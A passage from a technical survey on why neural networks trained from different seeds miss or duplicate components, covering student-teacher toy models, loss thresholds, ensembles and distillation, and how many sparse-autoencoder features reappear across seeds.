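Pinson also trained networks with 250 hidden units to separate airplanes and cats from cars and birds, using 200 CIFAR-10 images. With very small starting weights, many units ended up almost parallel. Merging them left 150 units and raised the loss by 0.1%. With starting weights of a more usual size, merging units did affect the loss. In both cases, a unit's angle to its target early in training helped predict its final size. Nobody knows the full list of components for these images, so the experiment shows how copies arise but not whether the networks missed any components.

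Martinelli and colleagues object that Pinson's analysis requires starting weights close to zero and assumes that the set of inputs activating each unit stays the same. Pinson accepts that this set changes once the loss begins to fall, and that a small unit may then catch up. The shape of the loss around a copy determines whether the unit can move to a missing component.

### Why a copy tends to stay

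In the ten-component example, suppose that two units with incoming weights of length 1 lie on v_1, and that their outgoing weights, a_1 and a_2, add up to 1. Component j, with coefficient c, is missing. We then turn the first unit by an angle θ from v_1 toward v_j and leave everything else unchanged.

Two units with the activation function h, whose directions of length 1 are an angle φ apart, have an average product of cos³φ. After the turn, the first unit's average product with component 1 is cos³θ, and with h(v_j·x) it is sin³θ. Expanding the squared error gives

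change in loss = 2a_1²(1 − cos³θ) − 2a_1 c sin³θ.

The first term is the cost of leaving component 1, and the second is the benefit of starting to fit component j. For small angles, the change is approximately

3a_1²θ² − 2a_1 c θ³.

As the unit starts to turn from v_1 toward v_j, the harm grows with the square of the angle and the benefit only with its cube. The loss therefore rises, and gradient descent turns the unit back toward v_1, even though the unit would be more useful on v_j.

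The rise ends where tan θ = a_1/c. Beyond that angle, the gradient turns the unit toward v_j. The height of the barrier is 2a_1²(1 − c/√(a_1² + c²)), which for small a_1 is about a_1⁴/c². Halving a small outgoing weight thus makes the barrier about 16 times lower. For component 8, which Seed A lacks, c is 1/8:

| Outgoing weight a_1 | Angle at the top of the barrier | Height of the barrier | Change in loss after a full turn to v_j |
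|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76° | 0.379 | +0.375 |
| 0.25 | 63° | 0.069 | +0.063 |
| 0.1 | 39° | 0.0044 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | 4.6° | 0.0000006 | −0.0023 |

If seed A's four units on v_1 share the outgoing weight equally, the barrier for each is nearly twice the network's total loss of 0.038. For a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.01, there is almost no barrier, and the small random variations of ordinary training could carry it across. The units that stay small in Pinson's account are therefore the most able to move to a missing component, but they move slowly because the gradient on a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight.

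This calculation moves one unit at a time, and copies are less secure when both can move. Suppose the first unit turns toward v_j by θ_1 while the second turns the opposite way by θ_2, with a_1θ_1 = a_2θ_2. The two costs of leaving component 1 then cancel to second order. What remains is approximately

−2c(a_1θ_1³ − a_2θ_2³),

plus terms of fourth order. If a_1 is smaller than a_2, this is negative, so the loss falls. The slope is extremely shallow. With a_1 = 0.25 and a_2 = 0.75, turning only the first unit by 2.9 degrees raises the loss by 0.00046. If the second unit also turns by about 1 degree the other way, the loss falls by 0.0000033. Reversing both turns raises the loss, so on that side gradient descent moves the units back together. A pair of unequal copies in this example is therefore not a true local minimum, but training can remain near it for a very long time.

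Other activation functions can give a steeper way out. Let r(x) be the target minus the student's output, and move the two copies' incoming weights by (s/a_1)u and −(s/a_2)u, where u is any direction and s is small. To second order,

change in loss = −s²(1/a_1 + 1/a_2) × [average of r(x) σ″(w·x)(u·x)²],

where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. If some direction u makes this negative, the copies separate much faster. For the cubic example the average is zero in every direction, which is why only the shallow third-order slope remains.

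The factor in front is also why the signs of the outgoing weights matter. If the two weights have opposite signs, 1/a_1 + 1/a_2 has the opposite sign from their sum, so a split that was stable can become unstable. This is consistent with the network that Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues examined, which had unstable copies with a negative share.

Copying can be a temporary stage. Martinelli and colleagues trained a three-unit student on a four-unit teacher, and the student stopped at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then went back to the same starting weights, split one unit into two copies with almost equal outgoing weights, and trained again. The larger student slowed near the loss where the smaller one had stopped. Then the two copies moved apart, and all four units matched the teacher.

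### Observations that would separate the explanations

The simplest test of whether chance explains the missing components is to train students of several widths on equally strong components. If students of width 10 missed, on average, fewer than the 3.5 out of ten components expected by chance, that would show that units tend not to learn components that others already represent. Very wide students cannot show this, because they would represent every component by chance alone.

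A second prediction is that when components differ in strength, the weakest should be missing most often. If only chance mattered, strong components would be missing as often as weak ones. In the ten-component example, one can also multiply each component's coefficient by a unit's starting overlap with it before training, then check whether the unit ends on the component with the largest product.

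One can measure interaction between units by keeping one unit's starting weights fixed and drawing new ones for all the others. If the unit learns the same component every time, its own starting weights determine which one it learns; otherwise, the other units have influenced it. The experiment with an added fifth unit suggests that such influence will appear in a substantial share of runs, but it recorded only whether the whole student succeeded, not which component each unit learned.

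Further training can help distinguish slow learning from stable copying. If the missing component is only late, it should eventually appear, and the loss should drop further. If the network has a stable copy of another component instead, the loss should stay level until something disturbs the copy. To test this, one can turn the copy by hand toward the missing component, hold all the other weights fixed, and let it move. In the cubic example with c = 1/8, a copy with an outgoing weight of 0.05 should return if it is turned less than about 22 degrees and continue to the missing component if it is turned more. With an outgoing weight of 0.25, the threshold should be 63 degrees.

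## How low a loss must be to rule out a missing component

A loss rules out a missing component only if it is lower than any network without that component could reach. For uncorrelated components, this limit is roughly the component's share of the variance. The limit is much lower when other units can imitate the component or when the component affects few inputs, and the limits researchers have proved for general teachers can be lower still.

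### Uncorrelated components

In the ten-component example, let b_j be the average product of the student's output and h(v_j·x). This number measures how much of component j the output contains, and in a perfect fit it equals 1/j. Because the components are uncorrelated,

loss ≥ (1 − b_1)² + (1/2 − b_2)² + … + (1/10 − b_10)².

If the output contains nothing of component j, then b_j = 0 and the loss is at least 1/j². For component 10 this minimum is 0.01, or about 0.65% of the target's variance, so any loss below it shows that the student has learned some of component 10. Showing that the student has learned most of it requires an even lower loss. At a loss of 0.0025, b_10 is at most 0.05 from its correct value of 0.1, so the student is only guaranteed to have learned half of the component.

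Seed A's loss of 0.038 is just below 0.04, so it shows that components 1 to 5 are present. Seed B's loss of 0.043 shows only that components 1 to 4 are present, although each student has seven components.

The calculation assumes that if a student lacks a component, its output is uncorrelated with that component, which is not always true. In the earlier example of an eight-unit student and a 20-unit teacher, each component accounts for 5% of the variance, and the student leaves only 2.9% unexplained. The calculation would therefore rule out a missing component, even though 13 of the components share a single averaging unit in the student.

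Averaging works badly with the cubic h. A unit of length 1 midway between v_9 and v_10 can lower the loss by at most 0.0056, while a unit on v_9 alone lowers it by 0.0123.

### Components that resemble one another

ReLU units whose directions are close have similar outputs, so one can stand in for another. The formula that Sandbrink and colleagues use for the loss remaining at the best outgoing weights shows how well this works. Suppose the teacher has two ReLU units of length 1 at an angle θ, with outgoing weights of 1 and no biases, and the student has only one unit. For Gaussian inputs, we can rescale the earlier formula for I(u, v) to measure the similarity of two such units:

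ρ(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π,

which is 1 when they coincide. If the student's unit lies on one teacher unit, the remaining squared error is 1 − ρ(θ)² times the average square of the other teacher unit's output. If it lies midway between the two, the factor is 2[1 + ρ(θ) − 2ρ(θ/2)²].

| Angle between teacher units | Error with the student unit on one of them | Error with the student unit midway |
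|---|---|---|
| 90° | 90% | 35% |
| 60° | 63% | 11% |
| 30° | 22% | 1.5% |
| 10° | 2.9% | 0.06% |

(Percentages are of the average square of one teacher unit's output.)

For nearby directions, the error in the last column shrinks with the cube of the angle. At 10 degrees, a student with one unit too few has an error less than a thousandth of the missing component's output. This gives Sandbrink and colleagues good reason to use a strict success threshold of 10⁻¹⁸, because some of their teachers have units that all point in similar directions.

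They also check whether unsuccessful runs have converged. Unless a run's loss reaches 10⁻³⁰, they calculate the curvature where training stopped and count the point as a strict local minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction by more than a small amount. To rule out a missing component in a converged student, its loss needs to be lower only than that of the lowest trap, not that of every possible incomplete network. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, final losses formed separate clusters, which made complete fits easy to recognise. But the position of the lowest cluster depends on the teacher and isn't known in advance for an unfamiliar target.

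### Components that affect few inputs

The loss is an average over inputs, so a missing component adds loss in proportion to the fraction of inputs on which it is active. Suppose component 1 of the worked example were active on a random 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. A student without it would have an extra loss of 0.01, the same as a student without component 10. But on the inputs where component 1 is active, the first student's average squared error would be 1, which is 100 times as large.

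A finite test set may contain no inputs that activate a rarely used component. If the component is active on one input in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including no such input. The measured loss could then be exactly zero even if the network lacks the component. Any loss threshold therefore applies to the average over all possible inputs, and a test set must contain enough rare cases to estimate that average.

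### A guarantee for every teacher unit

In *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021) proved that a low enough loss rules out missing components, even if it is not zero. Their networks use the activation function |z|, with Gaussian inputs and no negative outgoing weights. The student has at least as many units as the teacher. Since |z| = |−z|, opposite directions count as the same.

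Let ε be the loss (half the average squared error) and r the number of teacher units, and suppose for simplicity that all teacher weight vectors have length 1. If ε is small enough, every teacher unit has at least one student unit within an angle of

C r ε^(1/3),

where C is a fixed constant. The student units within this angle also supply at least half of the teacher unit's strength. The bound does not depend on how many units the student has.

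The proof uses the bend in the absolute value function:

1. Suppose no student unit lies within an angle δ of some teacher unit w*. That unit's output, |w*·x|, bends where w*·x = 0. Consider only the thin slab of inputs around this bend where |w*·x| is at most τ.
2. Define a test function that equals |w*·x| minus its average within the slab, and equals zero outside it.
3. The average product of the test function and |w*·x| is of order τ³. Other units bend elsewhere and are linear across most of the slab, so their products with the test function nearly cancel. Together they amount to at most about rτ⁴/δ.
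4. If τ is a small enough multiple of δ/r, the product from the missing unit outweighs all the others. The error within the slab must then be at least of order (δ/r)³.

If some teacher unit has no student unit within δ of it, the loss is therefore at least of this order. A loss below this order thus means that every teacher unit has a student unit within δ, which bounds the angle between them.

The bound contains a cube root because of copies. Suppose the teacher has one unit. A single student unit 5 degrees away from it leaves an error of about 0.7%, even with the best outgoing weight. Two student units, one 5 degrees to each side, leave only 0.03%, because their deviations mostly cancel. Zhou and colleagues show that at an angle δ, the loss is of order δ³ for the pair, compared with δ² for a single unit. So no general bound can shrink faster than the cube root of the loss.

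The proof of the closeness result requires the angle to be no larger than Δ, the smallest angle between any two teacher units, which suggests that ε must be below about (Δ/r)³ times a constant. Zhou and colleagues also prove that below a certain loss, gradient descent with small steps continues to zero loss, because the gradient cannot vanish before then. The threshold in that proof is a constant times Δ³⁶/r¹⁶² for teacher units of length 1.

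| Teacher | Threshold for a nearby student unit | Threshold for convergence to zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular units of length 1 | 0.5 × a constant | 2 × 10⁻⁴² × a constant |
| Twice as many units | 8 times lower | 6 × 10⁴⁸ times lower |
| Half the smallest angle | 8 times lower | 7 × 10¹⁰ times lower |
| Weakest unit half as strong | 32 times lower | 10²⁴ times lower |

Zhou and colleagues do not give values for the constants, so neither column provides a loss one could use as a test. Even with those values, the convergence threshold would be unusable, because double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and rounding alone can produce squared errors of around 10⁻³², far above 10⁻⁴².

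These thresholds are low enough to rule out a missing component, but they may be much lower than necessary. The exponents are large because the proof combines several inequalities, each of which loses some precision. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with perpendicular, equally strong ReLU units, the traps had losses above 0.01. The theorem is useful because it shows that a positive threshold exists and how it depends on the teacher.

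The restriction to non-negative outgoing weights matters because without it, two student units in the same direction could have opposite outgoing weights and cancel, and nothing would pull them toward a teacher unit. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, removed the restriction by adding weight decay, which shrinks such pairs because they add to the weight penalty without improving the fit. Their result covers ReLU units with outgoing weights of either sign, provided the student can fit the linear part of the target separately.

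Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, so even the best network no longer has a loss of zero. Zhou and Ge therefore measure the gap between the network's penalised loss and the lowest one a network of any width could reach. Every teacher unit again has a student unit within an angle proportional to the cube root of this gap. To use the result as a test, one would need to know both that lowest loss and the constants, which depend on the teacher.

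Wide students can also take a long time to reach a very low loss. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) proves that when a student with two or more ReLU units learns from a one-unit teacher, the loss falls as 1/t³, where t is training time. At this rate, reaching a loss of 10⁻¹⁸ takes 100,000 times as long as reaching 10⁻³. A student with no extra units converges exponentially faster. Extra width makes a complete fit more likely, but it can also make that fit harder to confirm from the loss.

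### Sudden learning under a smooth loss curve

Ren and colleagues show why missing components do not appear in the loss curve as an unfinished series of drops when there are many components of unequal strength. They train both layers together from very small starting weights, using a fresh random input at every step.

Take the fourth Hermite polynomial as the activation function. Let s be the squared overlap between a student unit's direction and the component it will learn, and let a be the component's coefficient. While s is small, it grows approximately at the rate 8as², which gives

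s(t) = 1 / (1/s(0) − 8at).

The formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(8a s(0)), and the unit learns its component around this time. With 2,048 inputs, a typical starting value of s is 1/2,048. After 90% of the waiting time, s has grown only tenfold, to about 0.005, and the unit has barely affected the loss. It then aligns with the component comparatively quickly, and the loss drops.

The student takes longer to learn weaker components. If component j has coefficient 1/j and all the starting overlaps are equal, the student takes j times as long to learn component j as to learn component 1. The separate drops in the loss then merge into a smooth curve. If the target has 1,024 such components and the student has learned the first 100, it still lacks 924 of them, or 90%, but only 0.55% of the variance is unexplained. Learning the next component lowers the remaining loss by about 1%, which is too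 little to stand out on the curve.

Ren and colleagues proved that if the coefficients in this setting are proportional to j^(−β), with β greater than 1/2, the total loss approximately follows the power law t^(−(2β − 1)/β) until the student runs out of units. In their simulation with 1,024 components and β = 0.8, the loss curves were smooth and levelled off at a height determined by the student's width. In theory, a student with m units learns roughly the m strongest components, apart from logarithmic factors, and the components it doesn't learn determine the height of the plateau.

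Even someone who knew both the loss and the coefficients could not tell exactly which components are missing, because the waiting time also depends on the starting overlap. To predict the order of learning, Ren and colleagues repeatedly pick the unit and component with the largest a × s(0), the coefficient times the starting squared overlap, and remove both from the list. A component with a 10% smaller coefficient than another can be learned first if its unit starts with a 20% larger squared overlap.

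This process largely avoids copies because once a unit has fitted a component, that component no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting the other units, which are still very small. About P log P units are enough to learn all P components, even when their strengths differ greatly. Oko and colleagues needed far more units for unequal components because their method trains the incoming weights without removing what the student has already learned. The result of Ren and colleagues requires an even activation function, perpendicular components and a very large number of inputs, so it does not contradict the copying seen in small ReLU networks. Even under these favourable conditions, a student can lack most of the components while its loss is low and still falling smoothly.

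### Training labels that need only some of the cues

In classification, the training loss can approach zero even if the network never learns one of the components. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explained this using images with several cues. A picture of a car may show its wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these can be enough to identify it.

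In their simplest example there are two classes, each with two cues. In 80% of the examples, both cues for the correct class are present. In another 10% only the first cue is present, and in the last 10% only the second. Every example also contains a weak trace of a cue from the other class. Training then has two stages:

1. The network learns one cue for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. These examples soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because the network already gives the correct answer by a wide margin.
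2. Too few examples remain for the network to learn the other cues. It memorises these examples instead, using random noise that identifies each one.

The network learns only one of the two cues, with even odds for each, depending on its random starting weights. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training examples but only 90% on new ones, and its errors occur on new inputs that show only the other cue. No threshold on the training loss can detect this gap, because the network memorises the training examples it would otherwise get wrong.

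An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different seeds, can recover the missing cues. The chance that ten networks all learn the same cue for a given class is 1 in 512. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for data with many classes and a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same units to different patches of an image. In their setting, each network fits its training data perfectly, but a single network makes at least 49 times as many errors on new data as an average over enough networks.

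Changing the training targets can make the missing cue affect the loss again. In knowledge distillation, a new network trains to reproduce the ensemble's outputs instead of the original labels. Suppose an example of class 1 contains a weak trace of a class 2 cue. The ensemble has learned that cue, so it gives class 2 a small score. A network without the cue gives class 2 a score of zero, which leaves an error for training to correct even though the network already classifies the example correctly. A low loss on these more detailed targets is therefore stronger evidence that the network has learned all the cues.

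Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the explanation on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a widely used image network, from different seeds:

| Networks | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the labels | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Trained by distillation | 73.6% | 75.6% |

All ten networks trained on the labels had close to 100% training accuracy. Averaging raised test accuracy by about five percentage points for these networks but by only two for the distilled networks, as expected if distillation had already taught each network most of the cues. Training the sum of ten networks as a single large network gave only 68.9%, so the larger number of weights cannot explain the ensemble's advantage.

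In another experiment, new networks received only some of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. With one eighth of the channels, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This suggests that different channels carry overlapping information about the correct class.

The evidence from photographs is indirect, because nobody has a complete list of the cues in them. Averaging might also help for reasons unrelated to missing cues, such as cancelling random errors. However, Allen-Zhu and Li report that averaging generally did not help on artificial data without multiple cues, even though accuracy varied more between seeds there than on CIFAR-100.

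In later group experiments by Chughtai and colleagues, networks trained from different seeds learned different subsets of representations, which supports one part of the explanation. But in those tasks a sufficient subset works for every input, so the experiments do not test whether a missing cue causes errors on particular inputs.

### Similar losses from different seeds

Many seeds could give nearly the same loss even if training has not found the best possible fit. The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* suggests that training could learn each of many internal structures with a certain probability. The loss adds up the effects of all the missing structures, so by the law of large numbers it would come out similar each time. The post makes an exception for the training loss of very overparameterised networks, which can approach its minimum. It presents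 no experiment, but a simple calculation can check the reasoning.

Suppose a target has N equally strong, uncorrelated components, and each is missing with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The average unexplained variance is then 5% for any N, but the variation between seeds depends on N:

| Number of components | Average unexplained variance | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
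| 10 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

With 10,000 components, nearly all seeds would have losses between 4.5% and 5.5%. Each would lack about 500 components, but two seeds would have only about 25 missing components in common. Networks can therefore have similar losses despite large differences in what they have learned.

The argument works only if no single component matters much. If each component in the ten-component example had a 5% chance of being missing, the standard deviation of the loss across seeds would be about 15% of the variance, mainly because a few seeds would lack component 1. Similar losses would then be evidence against strong components being randomly missing, but would provide little evidence about the weak ones.

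Losses can also agree without any averaging. The eight-unit student, for example, has the same loss whichever seven components it matches. The post also allows for this when it suggests that training may learn a roughly fixed number of structures.

The CIFAR-100 networks show that the same caution applies to accuracy. The standard deviation of test accuracy across the ten networks was only 0.43 percentage points. If each network had independently had a 72% chance of classifying each of the 10,000 test images correctly, the standard deviation would have been about 0.45 points. So the small variation does not show that the networks classify the same images correctly, and the benefit of averaging shows that they often do not.

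Averaging the outputs of seeds A and B gives a loss of 0.031, lower than either student's, which shows that the students differ. The average contains half of component 7 and half of component 8. But the comparison doesn't reveal that both students lack components 9 and 10. The average lacks them too, and their absence accounts for 0.022 of its loss.

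## Whether different seeds learn the same space in different coordinates

Seeds A and B represent different things. But two students can represent exactly the same thing without sharing any individual hidden feature, even if neither has spare units. Whether this can happen depends on the shape of the components, as comparing squares and cubes shows.

### Squares fix a subspace but no directions

Consider a target that adds up r squares,

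q(x) = (v_1·x)² + (v_2·x)² + … + (v_r·x)²,

where the directions v_j are orthonormal. Their span is the set of all weighted sums of them. Now rotate the directions within this span, so that each new direction is

u_i = O_i1 v_1 + O_i2 v_2 + … + O_ir v_r.

For a rotation, the columns of the table O have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Squaring u_i·x and adding over all i gives

Σ_i (u_i·x)² = Σ_j Σ_k (Σ_i O_ij O_ik) (v_j·x)(v_k·x).

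The sum over i in brackets is the dot product of columns j and k, so it is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. The mixed terms disappear, which leaves q(x). Geometrically, q(x) is the squared length of the part of x that lies in the span, and a length doesn't depend on the axes used to measure it.

With four components, for example, one student could have its units on v_1 to v_4 and another on

- u_1 = (v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4)/2
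- u_2 = (v_1 + v_2 − v_3 − v_4)/2
- u_3 = (v_1 − v_2 + v_3 − v_4)/2
- u_4 = (v_1 − v_2 − v_3 + v_4)/2.

If both students use the activation function z² and outgoing weights of 1, both have zero loss. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, is the usual measure of how alike their directions are. Here it is 0.5 or −0.5 for all 16 pairs of units, so no unit in one student has a close match in the other.

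Unequal strengths do not remove this freedom. If the target is (v_1·x)² + (1/4)(v_2·x)², the same calculation works with v_2/2 in place of v_2. A rotation by 45 degrees then gives two units that point 53 degrees apart and reproduce the target exactly. The choice of components for a target made of squares is therefore partly arbitrary, so it makes little sense to ask whether a student has found the right directions, although it can still lack a dimension of the subspace.

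### Cubes fix the directions too

The second derivatives show why the ten-component example is different. For q they form the matrix 2(v_1v_1ᵀ + … + v_rv_rᵀ), which is the same at every input and depends only on the span. For the cubic target, the matrix at an input y is

√6 [(v_1·y) v_1v_1ᵀ + (1/2)(v_2·y) v_2v_2ᵀ + … + (1/10)(v_10·y) v_10v_10ᵀ],

which changes with y. Suppose a student with ten units, incoming weights w_1 to w_10 and activation function h matches this target exactly. Its second derivatives must then agree with the target's everywhere, and this forces each unit onto one of the v_j:

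1. The target depends on ten perpendicular directions, so the ten vectors w_i must span the same ten-dimensional space. None of them can be a weighted sum of the others.
2. We can therefore choose a y in this space that is perpendicular to every w_i except w_1. At this y only unit 1 contributes to the student's matrix, which is a multiple of w_1w_1ᵀ.
3. The target's matrix has this form only if y is perpendicular to all but one of the v_j. The vector w_1 must then point along that v_j or directly against it.

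The same holds for the other nine units, so two ten-unit students with zero loss must have the same features, apart from order and sign. The argument fails when the student has spare units. The twelve-unit student described earlier fits the same target without a unit on v_1 or v_2, so a wider student can fit the target in more than one basis.

Comparing each direction with the other student's whole span distinguishes the two kinds of difference. Every u_i above lies in the span of v_1 to v_4. But seed B has v_8, which is perpendicular to every direction in seed A.

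### Matching units in image networks

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared the units of four image classifiers trained from different seeds, each with five convolutional layers. The classifiers' accuracies were all between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers compared two units by measuring the correlation between their activations on the same images.

Li and colleagues first matched each unit in one network with a single unit in the other. In one version, several units could share a match, and in the other, each unit needed its own. This difference matters when networks contain copies. If one student has four units on v_1 and another has only one, one-to-one matching leaves three of the four without a good match, although both students have the component. Li and colleagues suspected something similar in their networks, where one might use six units for a subspace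 of faces and another only five.

The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

The researchers then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units in these layers therefore carry similar information, even where single units do not match. Predictions were poor in the other three layers, whatever the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers had learned different things or the fitting had failed.

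Finally, they clustered units from both networks by correlation. One cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. They concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the basis within them, and that some features appear in only one network.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate techniques with one definition. They record each unit's activations on a set of inputs as a vector. A group of units X in one network matches a group Y in the other if weighted sums of the vectors in Y reproduce every vector in X to within a chosen relative error ε, and vice versa. The union of two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest one. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the units and repeatedly deleting any that the remaining units in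 the other network cannot reproduce. A match is "simple" if it is not a union of smaller matches.

If networks trained from different seeds differed only by rotations within small subspaces, they should have many small simple matches. Wang and colleagues found few, even in the layers closest to the input and output, where overall similarity was highest. In most convolutional layers of the VGG and ResNet networks they tested, the largest match covered only a small share of the units, and almost none in deep networks. They left open whether the networks had learned different content or this kind of match is the wrong measure.

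The measure can miss shared content, as in the example with four squares. The output (u_1·x)² contains products such as (v_1·x)(v_2·x), which no weighted sum of the four outputs (v_j·x)² can produce. For Gaussian inputs, the best weighted sum leaves a relative error of about 0.71. The two students would therefore count as unmatched at any ε below that, although their weights span the same subspace and their final outputs are identical. Low similarity between hidden activations is weak evidence that two networks differ in content.

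### How many features two sparse autoencoders share

The most detailed recent measurements come from sparse autoencoders, because training many of them on the same activations takes fairly little compute. Each hidden unit has encoder weights, which determine which activations switch it on, and decoder weights, which are the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the common TopK design, only the k most active units contribute to each reconstruction.

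Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Autoencoders with 131,000 hidden units, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Those with 32,768 hidden units, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

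*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a looser rule. It also matches features one to one at a threshold of 0.7, but compares only decoder directions and finds as many pairs as possible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a far smaller autoencoder, with 15 hidden units, on activations averaged over whole sentences from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across the ten possible pairs of five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features matched. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use the loosest rule in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, allowing several features to share a partner.

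| Study | Trained on | Hidden units | Matching rule, with a cosine threshold of 0.7 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentences from a reasoning model | 15 | One to one | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | One to one, decoder only | 91.8% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | Same | 87.0% |
| Same | Same | 32,768 | Same | 54.5% |
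| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Many to one, decoder only | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One to one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Same | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |

The rows differ in model, width and rule, so the gap between 93% and 30% has no single cause. Whether features may share a partner seems to matter little, since Paulo and Belrose tried it both ways, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and each group got almost the same matches either way. Width matters within each study that varied it, although *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also doubled the number of active units at its largest width. Paulo and Belrose found that more active units reduce the overlap and that longer training increases it.

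Very few matches at a cosine threshold of 0.7 are accidental, even though it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it.

### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unmatched features are different coordinates for the same subspace. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 64 active units on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature's. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

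Most features fell near one end or the other. In the paper's two counts, 45% and 52% of features were stable, and 8% and 9.8% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. In automatically generated descriptions of the features, the word "substring" appeared for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to phrases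 such as "so as to".

The evidence for a shared subspace comes from the decoder directions. Using sets of equal size, the researchers estimated that unstable features effectively used 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, and stable features about 80%. The main directions of one seed's unstable features accounted for another seed's unstable features almost as well as the second seed's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to pick out the unstable features in one seed worked about as well in another.

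Some agreement between such large subspaces is unavoidable, since a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions captures, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction. The comparison is more informative with fewer dimensions, and the classifier result does not depend on the size of the subspace.

A toy model shows how a shared subspace could produce unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. They made each artificial activation by adding eight of the features, then trained autoencoders on these activations from several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared across seeds almost every time and closely matched the true ones. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace they occupied was much more similar across seeds than expected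 by chance.

The researchers also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, and unstable features outnumbered stable ones over a wide range of matching thresholds. The trained model's stable features therefore don't come only from the autoencoder's design or the text. But automatic descriptions could still score highly on the untrained network.

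### Good reconstruction with different features

Reconstruction quality is weak evidence of which features an autoencoder has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one, although they contained fewer unstable features. Some of the chosen features drifted during that training toward directions that reappear less often, so those directions may help reconstruction rather than being noise.

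In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they varied the amount of data. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The results below are for the language model Gemma 2 2B and two autoencoder designs. BatchTopK limits the average number of active units, while the ReLU design penalises activity.

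| Training tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The BatchTopK autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below those trained on 500 million, on a scale where 1 means that replacing the activations with their reconstruction does not affect the language model's predictions. But only 2.2% of the features met the matching rule.

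These figures do not measure the effect of the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. The runs may therefore have shared a seed. If so, the difference in data was enough to change most of the features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two dictionaries (the sets of learned features) converge as data grows, if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions have the same features apart from order. A target made of squares violates the second condition, so no amount of data would determine its basis.

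### Different coordinates or missing features

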